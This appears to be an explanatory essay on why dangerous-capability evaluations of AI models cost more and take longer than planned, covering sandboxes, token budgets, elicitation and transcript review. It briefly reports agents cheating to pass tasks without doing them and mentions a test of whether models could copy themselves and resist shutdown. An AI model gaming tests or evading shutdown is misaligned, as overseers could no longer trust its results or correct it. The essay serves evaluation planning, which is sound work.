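# Why AI safety evaluations planned as routine need new infrastructure

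## What a safety evaluation consists of and how its cost is estimated

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can or would do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, run them too. These may be nonprofits such as METR, private companies, or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Many tests already exist as published software, but a planner can reasonably treat the work as rerunning that software on a new model only if everything the test depends on is already in place.

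### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies

The simplest safety evaluation is a set of questions. An evaluator might ask a model a few hundred questions about troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and have a second model grade the answers against a marking scheme that biologists wrote.

An agent evaluation sets a task for an agent, an AI model that works in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's extensive use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a flag hidden in a target computer system. Such tasks run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting other systems.

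An uplift study compares how well two groups of people do on a task, one using AI and the other using existing tools such as internet search. The Institute also employs specialists to probe models by hand, which requires mostly expert time and usually covers each scenario only once.

Developers need evaluation results to apply their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it has, the developer must add safeguards and test those too. Outside assessors check the developer's work, study the same question with other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

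Governments want the results so they can prepare for what is coming, and in the European Union the results also have a regulatory use. Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act commit to a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. These requirements tie much of the work to a release date. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

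### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluator starts by taking tasks from a public collection or writing new ones. The tasks must be hard enough to tell the best models apart. A test is saturated when those models pass it too often for this, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises anyone testing leading models to watch for saturation. The Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, also warns against adjusting prompts on the items used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. Under this rule, a result based on 100 items requires about 330–500 items in total, though the Network adds that a very large collection can use a smaller tuning share.

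The next component is the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 10% is strong or weak. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR contracts professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at most of its tasks.

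The evaluator then needs access to the model. For a public model, an account may be enough. For an unreleased one, METR has to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. For an open-weight model, it must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because METR's tasks are private, retains no data. The AI Security Institute also asks for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, since refusals can hide what the model can do.

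An agent needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. Choosing the scaffold is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Elicitation also covers prompts, settings and sometimes extra training. Models respond differently to these choices, so some of the work must be repeated for each new model. In 2024, METR called elicitation labour-intensive but hoped that a small team, once set up and experienced, could do it within a month. If the agent can run code it writes, the evaluator must have a sandbox ready by this stage.

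The runs begin only at this point. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. METR makes six runs for each task, about 1,000 in total. Each run has a time limit and a token budget, which is the most text the agent may process, counted in word fragments called tokens.

Grading can take almost no work when the answer is a multiple-choice letter or a captured flag. Open-ended answers need a marking scheme and a grading model, and the International Network wants people to check a sample of that model's marks. Review is harder to automate. In its example protocol, METR (2024) asked that someone read the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum and work out why, to make sure that the cause was not a faulty task, scoring script or scaffold. Review hours therefore rise with the number of runs and the number of failures. METR's reviewers also look for runs in which the agent found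 a way to score without doing the task. The evaluator then writes the report. The AI Security Institute drafts and approves much of its report before it receives the model, to leave less work near the deadline.

Infrastructure here means whatever must exist before a run can provide valid evidence. If an agent fails because its browser crashed, for example, that run is not evidence about the agent. Infrastructure includes software, servers, secure environments, task suites, laboratories for the studies that need them, and staff who know how to use all of this.

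### The budget

A simple formula covers most evaluations:

total = fixed costs + (models × tasks × repeats × cost per run) + (review hours × hourly cost)

Infrastructure that the evaluator lacks counts as a fixed cost. Elicitation does not fit the formula well because its cost is neither one-time nor per run. The simplest approach is to count it as a fixed cost once for each model.

Suppose, using illustrative round numbers, that an evaluator wants to re-run an existing agent test on two models, with 100 tasks and five repeats of each. That makes 1,000 runs, which cost $5,000 at $5 each. Reviewers read 200 transcripts at 15 minutes each, which takes 50 hours and costs another $5,000 at $100 an hour. The tasks, scaffold and sandbox already exist and need no changes, so fixed costs are zero and the total is $10,000.

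Now suppose the existing sandbox is unsafe for the new models and nobody noticed. Two engineers spend five weeks building another, a total of 400 hours at the same hourly rate. The fixed cost is $40,000 and the total is $50,000, five times the plan, even though the estimates for runs and review were exactly right. If the new sandbox serves ten evaluations, it costs $4,000 per evaluation. The $40,000 can be charged to the first evaluation or spread across all ten, but somebody has to find the money before the first run.

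Published planning figures vary enormously, partly because they price different things:

- METR's 2024 protocol aimed at something a small team could complete in around a month with a few million dollars.
- The AI Security Institute expected its lightest, automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and its most intensive ones several weeks.
- Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, allow volunteers five weeks to convert published tests to a common format.
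- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns broader audits of AI companies, contains estimates from $300,000–$600,000 for the lightest audit to several million dollars a year for the deepest, "with very high uncertainty".

These are targets and guesses. None of them records what an evaluation actually cost.

### Four ways an estimate fails

An estimate can be wrong because it uses the wrong unit price or quantity, because it omits an item, or because somebody has to rebuild a tool or test. The table applies each of these problems to the illustrative $10,000 re-run.

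| What happens | Fixed costs | Runs | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Wrong price: a run costs $15, not $5 | $0 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Wrong quantity: ten repeats, not five, and twice the review | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Omitted item: no usable sandbox | $40,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Rebuild: a faulty grading tool takes 100 hours to replace, and all runs and review start again | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

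Prices are the easiest of these to check in advance. The International Network recommends small runs on part of the data before the full run, and these show roughly what the full run will cost. Last year's price is a less reliable guide. *The Price of Progress* (2025) documents that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen steeply, while the cost of running whole benchmarks has held steady or risen.

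An evaluator may be unable to know at the start how many times the tasks must be run. Under METR's 2024 protocol, an evaluator who needs 95% confidence that a model is below a danger threshold runs every task once and calculates the confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either treats the model as above it or runs every task again, repeating this until the interval no longer includes the threshold. One round may be enough for a weak model, but models close to the threshold, for which the result matters most, may need many.

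For question sets, Abbas and colleagues estimate the number of repeats from a pilot of 100 questions asked ten times each. They look for a number of repeats, K, at which E[σᵢ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x̄). Here E[σᵢ²] is the average variance in a model's score when it answers the same question repeatedly, and Var(x̄) is the variance between the average scores of different questions. If both variances were 0.10, five repeats would bring E[σᵢ²]/K down to 0.02, and further repeats would add little. The pilot requires 1,000 answers, which is inexpensive for short questions but could be prohibitively expensive for long agent tasks.

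Planners are most likely to leave something out of an estimate when they have not run that kind of study before. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues assumed that an uplift study would be "relatively low-cost" to develop because it involves no lengthy technical process. The AI Security Institute, however, calls such studies time-consuming and says they need very careful design and analysis.

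Even simple, published tests sometimes need rebuilding. Abbas and colleagues require a converted test to reproduce the original results to within 5%. Larger gaps are fairly common because the original authors often leave out exact settings, and each gap needs investigating. Whenever the code changes, someone must repeat the manual checks.

An overrun is any money, staff time or calendar time that an evaluation takes beyond what the evaluator planned for it. Every row of the table below the first is an overrun. Scope growth means replacing a planned test with a larger one because the planned test could not answer the question. If both models in the example had passed nearly every task, the evaluator would have spent $10,000, on budget, and learned little about where their abilities end. A harder test would then be a new purchase. The AI Security Institute plans for scope growth by running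 more intensive tests when its light automated tests give a worrying result. METR seems to have been less prepared for it. In 2024 it thought its task suite was ["fairly unlikely"](#) to saturate prematurely. Since May 2026 its results page, which is based on a later suite, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours of human working time are unreliable.

Distinguishing an overrun from scope growth requires both the planned and actual figures for the same evaluation. A large bill alone doesn't establish either. An evaluator's statement that the work took longer than expected is evidence of an overrun, but doesn't show how large the overrun was.

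### When evaluation was routine

In the early 2020s, planners who called an evaluation routine were often right. The standard test of a language model was a fixed question set such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Anthropic said in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that it could use MMLU "off the shelf". Such a test needs no sandbox, tools or expert graders, so its fixed costs are close to zero and a run costs only as much as a short answer. For HELM, a wider collection that Stanford maintained, Anthropic only had to give Stanford's researchers access to its models.

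Question sets of this type are still among the cheapest safety evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft US guidance, recommends considering automated benchmarks particularly when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources.

Even in 2023, though, the description did not fit every question set. Anthropic wrote that BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social bias, was "more difficult than we anticipated". It found no working open-source version, so one of its best engineers spent an uninterrupted week building one. That week covered only the re-use of an existing test, which had taken about two person-years to create, roughly a hundred times as long. The results were also hard to review. Some models scored a perfect zero for bias, and the team learned that these models were not answering the questions only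 after one of BBQ's developers suggested a simple check.

Just installing BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests by more than 450 authors, took significant engineering. Making it run fast enough would have meant rewriting it, and Anthropic dropped it.

The same account includes an early dangerous-capability evaluation, a test for abilities that could cause serious harm. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether Anthropic's models could gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. Anthropic expected the collaboration to be straightforward and had not accounted for its own engineers' time. It ended up assigning staff full-time to help the auditors, which left less time for its internal evaluations. Anthropic published neither a planned nor an actual figure for that help, so the size of the overrun it reported is unknown.

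## Compute: why the cost of a run is hard to predict

The illustrative budget above priced every run at $5. Real runs cost from a fraction of a cent to several hundred dollars, and an evaluator often can't tell beforehand where in that range a new model's runs will fall. Most published prices come from general capability tests rather than safety evaluations, but they are a reasonable guide because both use the same models and similar scaffolds.

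### Published prices

In 2022, running one model through HELM's 42 scenarios cost between $85 and $10,926 in API fees, the charges for using a model over the internet. These figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face that collects prices from many benchmarks. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing time. Even question sets could be expensive, but their cost was fairly easy to predict because the questions were fixed and the answers were short.

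Agents cost more per task, and their costs vary more. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. Costs differed widely between benchmarks. Taking one agent through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while Online Mind2Web, in which agents navigate live websites, averaged more than $450.

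PaperBench and MLE-bench, both from OpenAI, test whether agents can do machine-learning research. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 published papers. API fees come to about $400 per paper, and grading with a cheap model adds $66. Grading with OpenAI's stronger o1 model would cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the replication itself. In MLE-bench, the agent enters 75 past data-science competitions and gets 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. Renting the processors costs $2,700 in total, not including the agent's tokens.

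| Test | What the price covers | Price | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model, 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 in API fees | – |
| MLE-bench (2024) | One agent, 75 competitions, one attempt at each | about $5,500 | about $73 |
| PaperBench (2025) | One agent, 20 papers, with grading | about $9,500 | about $475 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) | Nine models, nine benchmarks | about $40,000 | about $1.84 |

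These costs are high, but they are not documented overruns. The closest thing to a planned cost is an estimate for tests that were never run. Kapoor and colleagues expected to pay about $20,000 to evaluate Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, half as much as everything else combined, and left it out.

### How the factors multiply

The cost of a run is roughly the number of tokens the agent processes times the price per token, plus the cost of any rented hardware. The price per token depends on the model. In September 2025, the same text was at least 150 times as expensive on Claude Opus 4.1 as on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

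The scaffold affects how many tokens the agent uses, for example by setting how much of a web page the model reads at each step. On Online Mind2Web, the Browser-Use scaffold running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, while SeeAct running GPT-5 cost $171. Their scores were two percentage points apart. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this ninefold gap in cost to the scaffold, but the models differ too, so it's unclear how much of the gap the scaffold explains. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* also describes a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks.

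The token budget then limits how long a struggling agent can continue. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a new model's tokens cost three times as much, its scaffold uses twice as many of them, and a larger budget makes runs five times as long. These increases multiply, so a $5 run becomes a $150 run.

Repeating each run multiplies the cost again. The Hugging Face article estimates that a statistically credible version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would need eight repeats, raising the cost from $40,000 to a projected total of about $320,000. The case for repeats rests on results like one from τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, where an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every run of every task, it would pass all eight only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). It must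 therefore be solving some tasks almost always and others only occasionally, and a single run per task can't show which are which.

Safety evaluators often need repeats for the opposite reason. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a task that an agent solves once in eight attempts may matter a great deal. The number of repeats worth running depends on the question, and a later section covers ways to manage with fewer.

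### Why identical runs cost different amounts

The cost of a run varies even when the model, task and setup stay the same. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models that each attempted 500 software-repair problems four times. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

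Small differences in an agent's path grow because the scaffold usually resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 100-step run contains 200,000 tokens of new text, but the model processes about 10.1 million tokens in total (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100)). Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens processed. Developers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, but Bai and colleagues found that input still accounted for most of the cost.

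These differences partly cancel out over hundreds of short tasks, but much less over ten very long ones. Dangerous-capability evaluations are moving toward fewer, longer tasks.

All the models also tended to use more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2, which apparently kept searching and rereading long after it had any chance of success. The cost of an evaluation therefore depends on how often the model fails, which the evaluator doesn't know before running it.

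Bai and colleagues tried two ways of predicting how many tokens each task would use, and neither worked well. The agents' forecasts of their own token use were too low and only loosely related to the real figures, with correlations of at most 0.39. Human ratings of difficulty weren't much better. Of the tasks that experts expected to take over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The remaining option is a small pilot with the actual model and scaffold, but an evaluator who gets access to the model a week before release may have little time for one.

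### What a token budget hides

An evaluator can always make the bill predictable by capping the tokens each run can use. The most the evaluation can cost is then the number of runs times the cost of a run that reaches the cap. But the cap can also change the result.

Until late 2025 this mattered less, because models tended to get stuck early and longer runs mostly wasted money. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how this changed. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, and each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. AISI's scaffold also summarised earlier work so that an agent could continue after reaching the limit on how much text a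 model can consider at once, and Irregular did something similar.

Recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds four points, the next 20 points require five doublings, or a budget 32 times as large.

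AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that it could not fully separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds. Other results support the same conclusion, however. On AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks, increasing tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that performance kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though each tenfold increase eventually helped less.

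A run that reaches its token budget is therefore different from one in which the agent gives a wrong answer. Statisticians call such a run a censored observation. When a medical trial ends after five years, the researchers know only that the surviving patients lived longer than that. Similarly, if an agent is still working when it reaches 2.5 million tokens, the evaluator knows only that this attempt needed more tokens or would never have succeeded. Counting the run as a failure is correct when measuring how often the agent succeeds within that budget, but may be badly wrong when judging whether the agent can do the task.

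McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's technical paper on the subject, handle this by plotting a curve. For each run *i*, let sᵢ be the final score and κᵢ the number of tokens at which the agent first reached it. Then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs gives the score at every budget *t* up to the cap, so smaller budgets don't need separate runs. If the curve is flat when it reaches the cap, the score there is probably close to the most that this setup can achieve. If the curve is still rising, the score is a lower bound on what the setup can achieve.

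The paper reports results for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those attempts the agent learned whether its submitted answers were right, and in the other five it did not. The table compares the usual budget, or the top of the range where published budgets vary, with the paper's much larger one.

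| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

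A small budget, then, was enough for HealthBench. The software tests gained little because their usual budgets were already large. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath subset had only 12 tasks. The paper also reuses AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit.

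Larger budgets don't always improve results, even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated what finished runs would have scored under lower spending limits. Higher spending produced more successes on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, but on BOTS v1, which tests defensive security work, the highest-scoring model cost less than several that did worse.

A cap is also a poor forecast of the actual bill. On four of the five benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, fewer than 8% of runs used up their budget. The rest ended earlier because the agent had succeeded or kept submitting the same answer. On TerminalBench, without feedback, 34% of runs used up their budget. An evaluator may reserve far too much money by budgeting for the cap on every run, or far too little by using last year's average.

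Results also depend on how the agent is allowed to use its tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it barely changed, and three of the newest models did worse. There is no single best way to use a fixed budget, and trying several ways costs more.

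### How the budget changes measured progress

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI made this estimate in February, before two new models beat the trend. The time horizon here is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI capped every run at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and said that this understated what the models could do.

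The July study compared that cap with 50 million tokens. The estimated horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14 with the larger budget. Newer models gained more because they make better use of extra tokens, so the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The technology news site The Decoder reports the study's doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. Other trend estimates also depend on their token budgets. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and cites horizons measured with 2 million tokens.

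I would not read much into the exact figure of 14 hours.

In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. AISI had found that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models passed so many tasks that it could not calculate a horizon, so the cap was partly compensating for a shortage of hard tasks. The July study used a statistical method that accounts for runs cut off by the budget, but no method can fully make up for a lack of tasks that the best models fail.

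Raising the maximum tokens per run from 2.5 million to 50 million, a factor of 20, is an increase in scope rather than an overrun.

### How tokens grow with the length of a task

If longer tasks need more tokens, an evaluator would like to know how many more. AISI plotted the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve a task against the time the task takes a skilled person. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship was a power law:

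tokens = a × hᵇ

Here *h* is human working time, *a* is a constant, and *b* determines how fast the token count grows with *h*. Doubling *h* doubles the token count if *b* is 1 and quadruples it if *b* is 2.

AISI gives a fitted exponent *b* of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. In the same footnote, it says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. These round figures imply a much larger exponent. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold and tokens about 1,000-fold, so *b* = log 1,000 / log 60 ≈ 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, *b* = log 1,000 / log 40 ≈ 1.9. Even with figures chosen to lower *b*, 9,000 tokens for the minute and one billion for the week, it is about 1.5.

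The two descriptions can't both hold for the same data. They may differ because the fit uses the cheapest successful run for each task, while the round figures describe more typical runs. Budget caps may also have lowered the fitted exponent, because long tasks that need more tokens than the cap allows never appear among the successes.

Other evidence favours the lower exponent, at least for tasks of up to a day or so. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is about 1.5 million tokens per human hour, which is consistent with "millions" for an hour-long task and an exponent near 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared models' token use with human solving times on a site of mathematical programming puzzles. Most of its fitted exponents were below 1, although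 it included only problems that the models solved fairly reliably.

The cost of human labour provides a further check. Estimates based on METR's data put a successful run near an agent's 50% time horizon at about 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. If wages and token prices stay the same, this share is proportional to hᵇ⁻¹. It is constant when *b* = 1, but when *b* = 0.7, a share of 3% on an hour-long task falls to about 1% on a week-long one. Under the round figures, tokens grow 1,000-fold while human time grows 40-fold, so the share rises 25-fold, from 3% to 75%.

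A steady 3% therefore matches the fitted exponent much better than the round figures do. The check isn't decisive, because it counts only successful runs, which tend to be cheaper, and because falling token prices could have hidden a rise in the number of tokens. It also doesn't cover week-long tasks. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

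The two estimates of token use lead to very different costs. In the March study, the most expensive 50-million-token runs cost just under $60, or about $1.20 per million tokens if they used their full token budget. At that price, a test of 100 week-long tasks, each run five times, would cost $36,000 if a run used 60 million tokens (1.5 million per human hour), or $72 per run. If a run used a billion tokens, the test would cost $600,000, or $1,200 per run. Nobody has published enough week-long runs to show which estimate is closer.

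Whichever exponent is right, it describes an average over tasks that take from minutes to many hours. The software-repair problems that Bai and colleagues studied span a much narrower range, which helps explain why difficulty for humans predicted so little there. The power law can help set a budget for a whole test suite, but it is a poor guide to any single task.

### Falling prices and who benefits from them

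Many runs are still cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10. Irregular's runs mostly averaged between $1 and $20, though a few especially hard challenges approached $100. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost $3,550 per model. That is less than the cost of one engineer for a week at the $100 an hour assumed earlier.

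The price of a given level of AI ability is also falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and much faster than the average trend.

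Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* cites studies with annual declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. Measured per completed task, however, these prices stopped falling, because reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and this increased token use faster than token prices fell.

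An evaluator checking whether a small new model can do what the best models did last year gets the full benefit of falling prices, because the test and the required score stay the same and the model is cheap. An evaluator at the frontier has to test a particular new model, usually at its launch price, and can't substitute a cheaper one that reaches the same score. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after release, so evaluating it at launch cost five times as much per token as evaluating it after the cut.

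The tests themselves also get longer. On the capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens for tasks they could solve, so the old tasks take less compute to run. But the newer models also solved harder tasks, so testing their limits requires even harder ones.

Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost on the order of millions of dollars per year. Evaluators could wait for the price to fall, but by then it would also have fallen for everyone else who might use the capability.

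## Engineering and review: why a one-day run takes weeks

An evaluator can predict the compute bill exactly and still badly misjudge how long the work will take. METR's time-horizon evaluation, whose steps METR describes publicly, looks like a simple re-run because the tasks, mostly software problems, already exist, as do estimates of how long people need for them. METR says the runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

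The day covers only the runs, and METR presumably doesn't plan its evaluations around it, so this is not a documented overrun. But a planner who counted only the time for the runs would underestimate the calendar time by a factor of at least 7 to 14.

### METR's process, step by step

METR first sets up access to the model, which can take a long time because developers keep changing their interfaces. Kapoor and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly while building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many scaffolds relied on, which broke them. A widely used library for calling models identified reasoning models by their names and did not classify GPT-5 as one. Anthropic also set a default spending limit of $5,000 a month, even for customers in its highest tier, so a larger evaluation needed special approval.

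Companies that host open-weight models can also change which model a name refers to. On the day DeepSeek released an update to its R1 model, the host Together AI began serving the update under the old model's name. Anyone who tested "R1" through Together AI before and after that day tested two different models. Checking for this uses almost no tokens, but somebody has to do it before the main runs.

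METR then does elicitation on a small development set, separate from the tasks that produce the final score. It chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures, meaning failures caused by the setup rather than the model.

METR then starts the main runs, six for each task. The runs are independent, so with enough servers all 1,000 or so can go at once, and the batch finishes when the slowest run does. That is why the theoretical figure can be as low as a day. It is also why restarts, which METR often needs, delay the schedule much more than they raise the bill. Suppose a server fault ruins 5% of the runs and the longest run takes most of a day. Repeating those 50 runs adds about 5% to the token bill but up to a full day to the schedule. If METR then finds a fault in one of the tasks during the repeat, an engineer has to fix it and METR has to wait again.

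After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. METR calculates the time horizon only after these decisions.

| Step | What it mostly uses | Would a compute-only budget include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access and interface debugging | Engineers' time | No |
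| Elicitation on the development set | Researchers' time, some tokens | Only the tokens |
| About 1,000 runs | Tokens and servers | Yes |
| Restarts and task repairs | Calendar time, engineers' time, some tokens | Only the tokens, if the planner allowed for repeats |
| Checks for cheating and for too small a token budget | Researchers' time, some tokens | Probably not |
| Human review and re-scoring | Reviewers' time | No |

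METR doesn't publish the hours behind each step, so it's unclear which of them fills most of the gap.

### How faults change a score

Publishing the first batch of runs without repairs is risky because environmental barriers, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, can be common in failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for these barriers, among other things. It found one in 56% of the failed tasks on AssistantBench (web research), 44% on SciCode (scientific programming) and 40% on CORE-Bench (reproducing published results).

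A barrier can only lower a score, but the logs don't show by how much. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 24 of its 60 failures involved a barrier. Without the barriers, its score would be somewhere between 40%, if it would have failed those 24 tasks anyway, and 64%, if it would have passed them all. To find the correct score, Kapoor and colleagues would have had to replay each run from the point of failure with the barrier removed, which they couldn't afford.

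The true effect may well be far below the maximum. Agents also met barriers in 28% of the SciCode tasks and 11% of the CORE-Bench tasks that counted as successes, so agents can often succeed despite a barrier. Kapoor and colleagues report human checks only for other categories of finding, so the accuracy of the barrier figures is uncertain.

Tool-call failures were even more common but seem to matter less. On SciCode, at least one occurred in 98% of failed runs and in every successful run. On CORE-Bench, the figures were 90% and 84%. If an agent mistypes a command and then corrects it, the score may not change, though the extra steps use more tokens. Errors that the scaffold hides are worse. If a provider rejects a request because the evaluator has sent too many, and the scaffold neither retries nor reports the problem, the run can be recorded as a wrong answer.

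Other faults push scores up. For τ-bench, the customer-service test, Kapoor and colleagues used a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. It gave the agent worked examples that turned out to include items from the test. The team discovered the leak only by analysing the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and threw out all the results from that scaffold. Without that analysis, they might have published inflated scores, which would have been worse than losing the money.

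A model's refusals can distort a result as badly as broken software. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each. In about 30% of one model's attempts, the transcript ran to around 800 messages, and nearly everything the model wrote was a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The runs had no rule for stopping after a refusal, so AISI paid for hundreds of refusals per attempt. More importantly, AISI could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had never tried, and a reader who saw only the pass rate would have mistaken the refusals for a lack of skill.

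Tasks that an evaluator has already used can also contain faults. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revision of its 170-task suite. METR had removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. These 55 tasks made up about a third of a suite that METR had already used for published results. Most of the new time horizons still fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that the faults had not badly distorted the earlier estimates. However, METR had also added 73 tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs.

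### Why people now read the transcripts

METR's 2024 protocol required reading only the runs that scored below the maximum. Successful runs now need checking too, because agents sometimes succeed by cheating.

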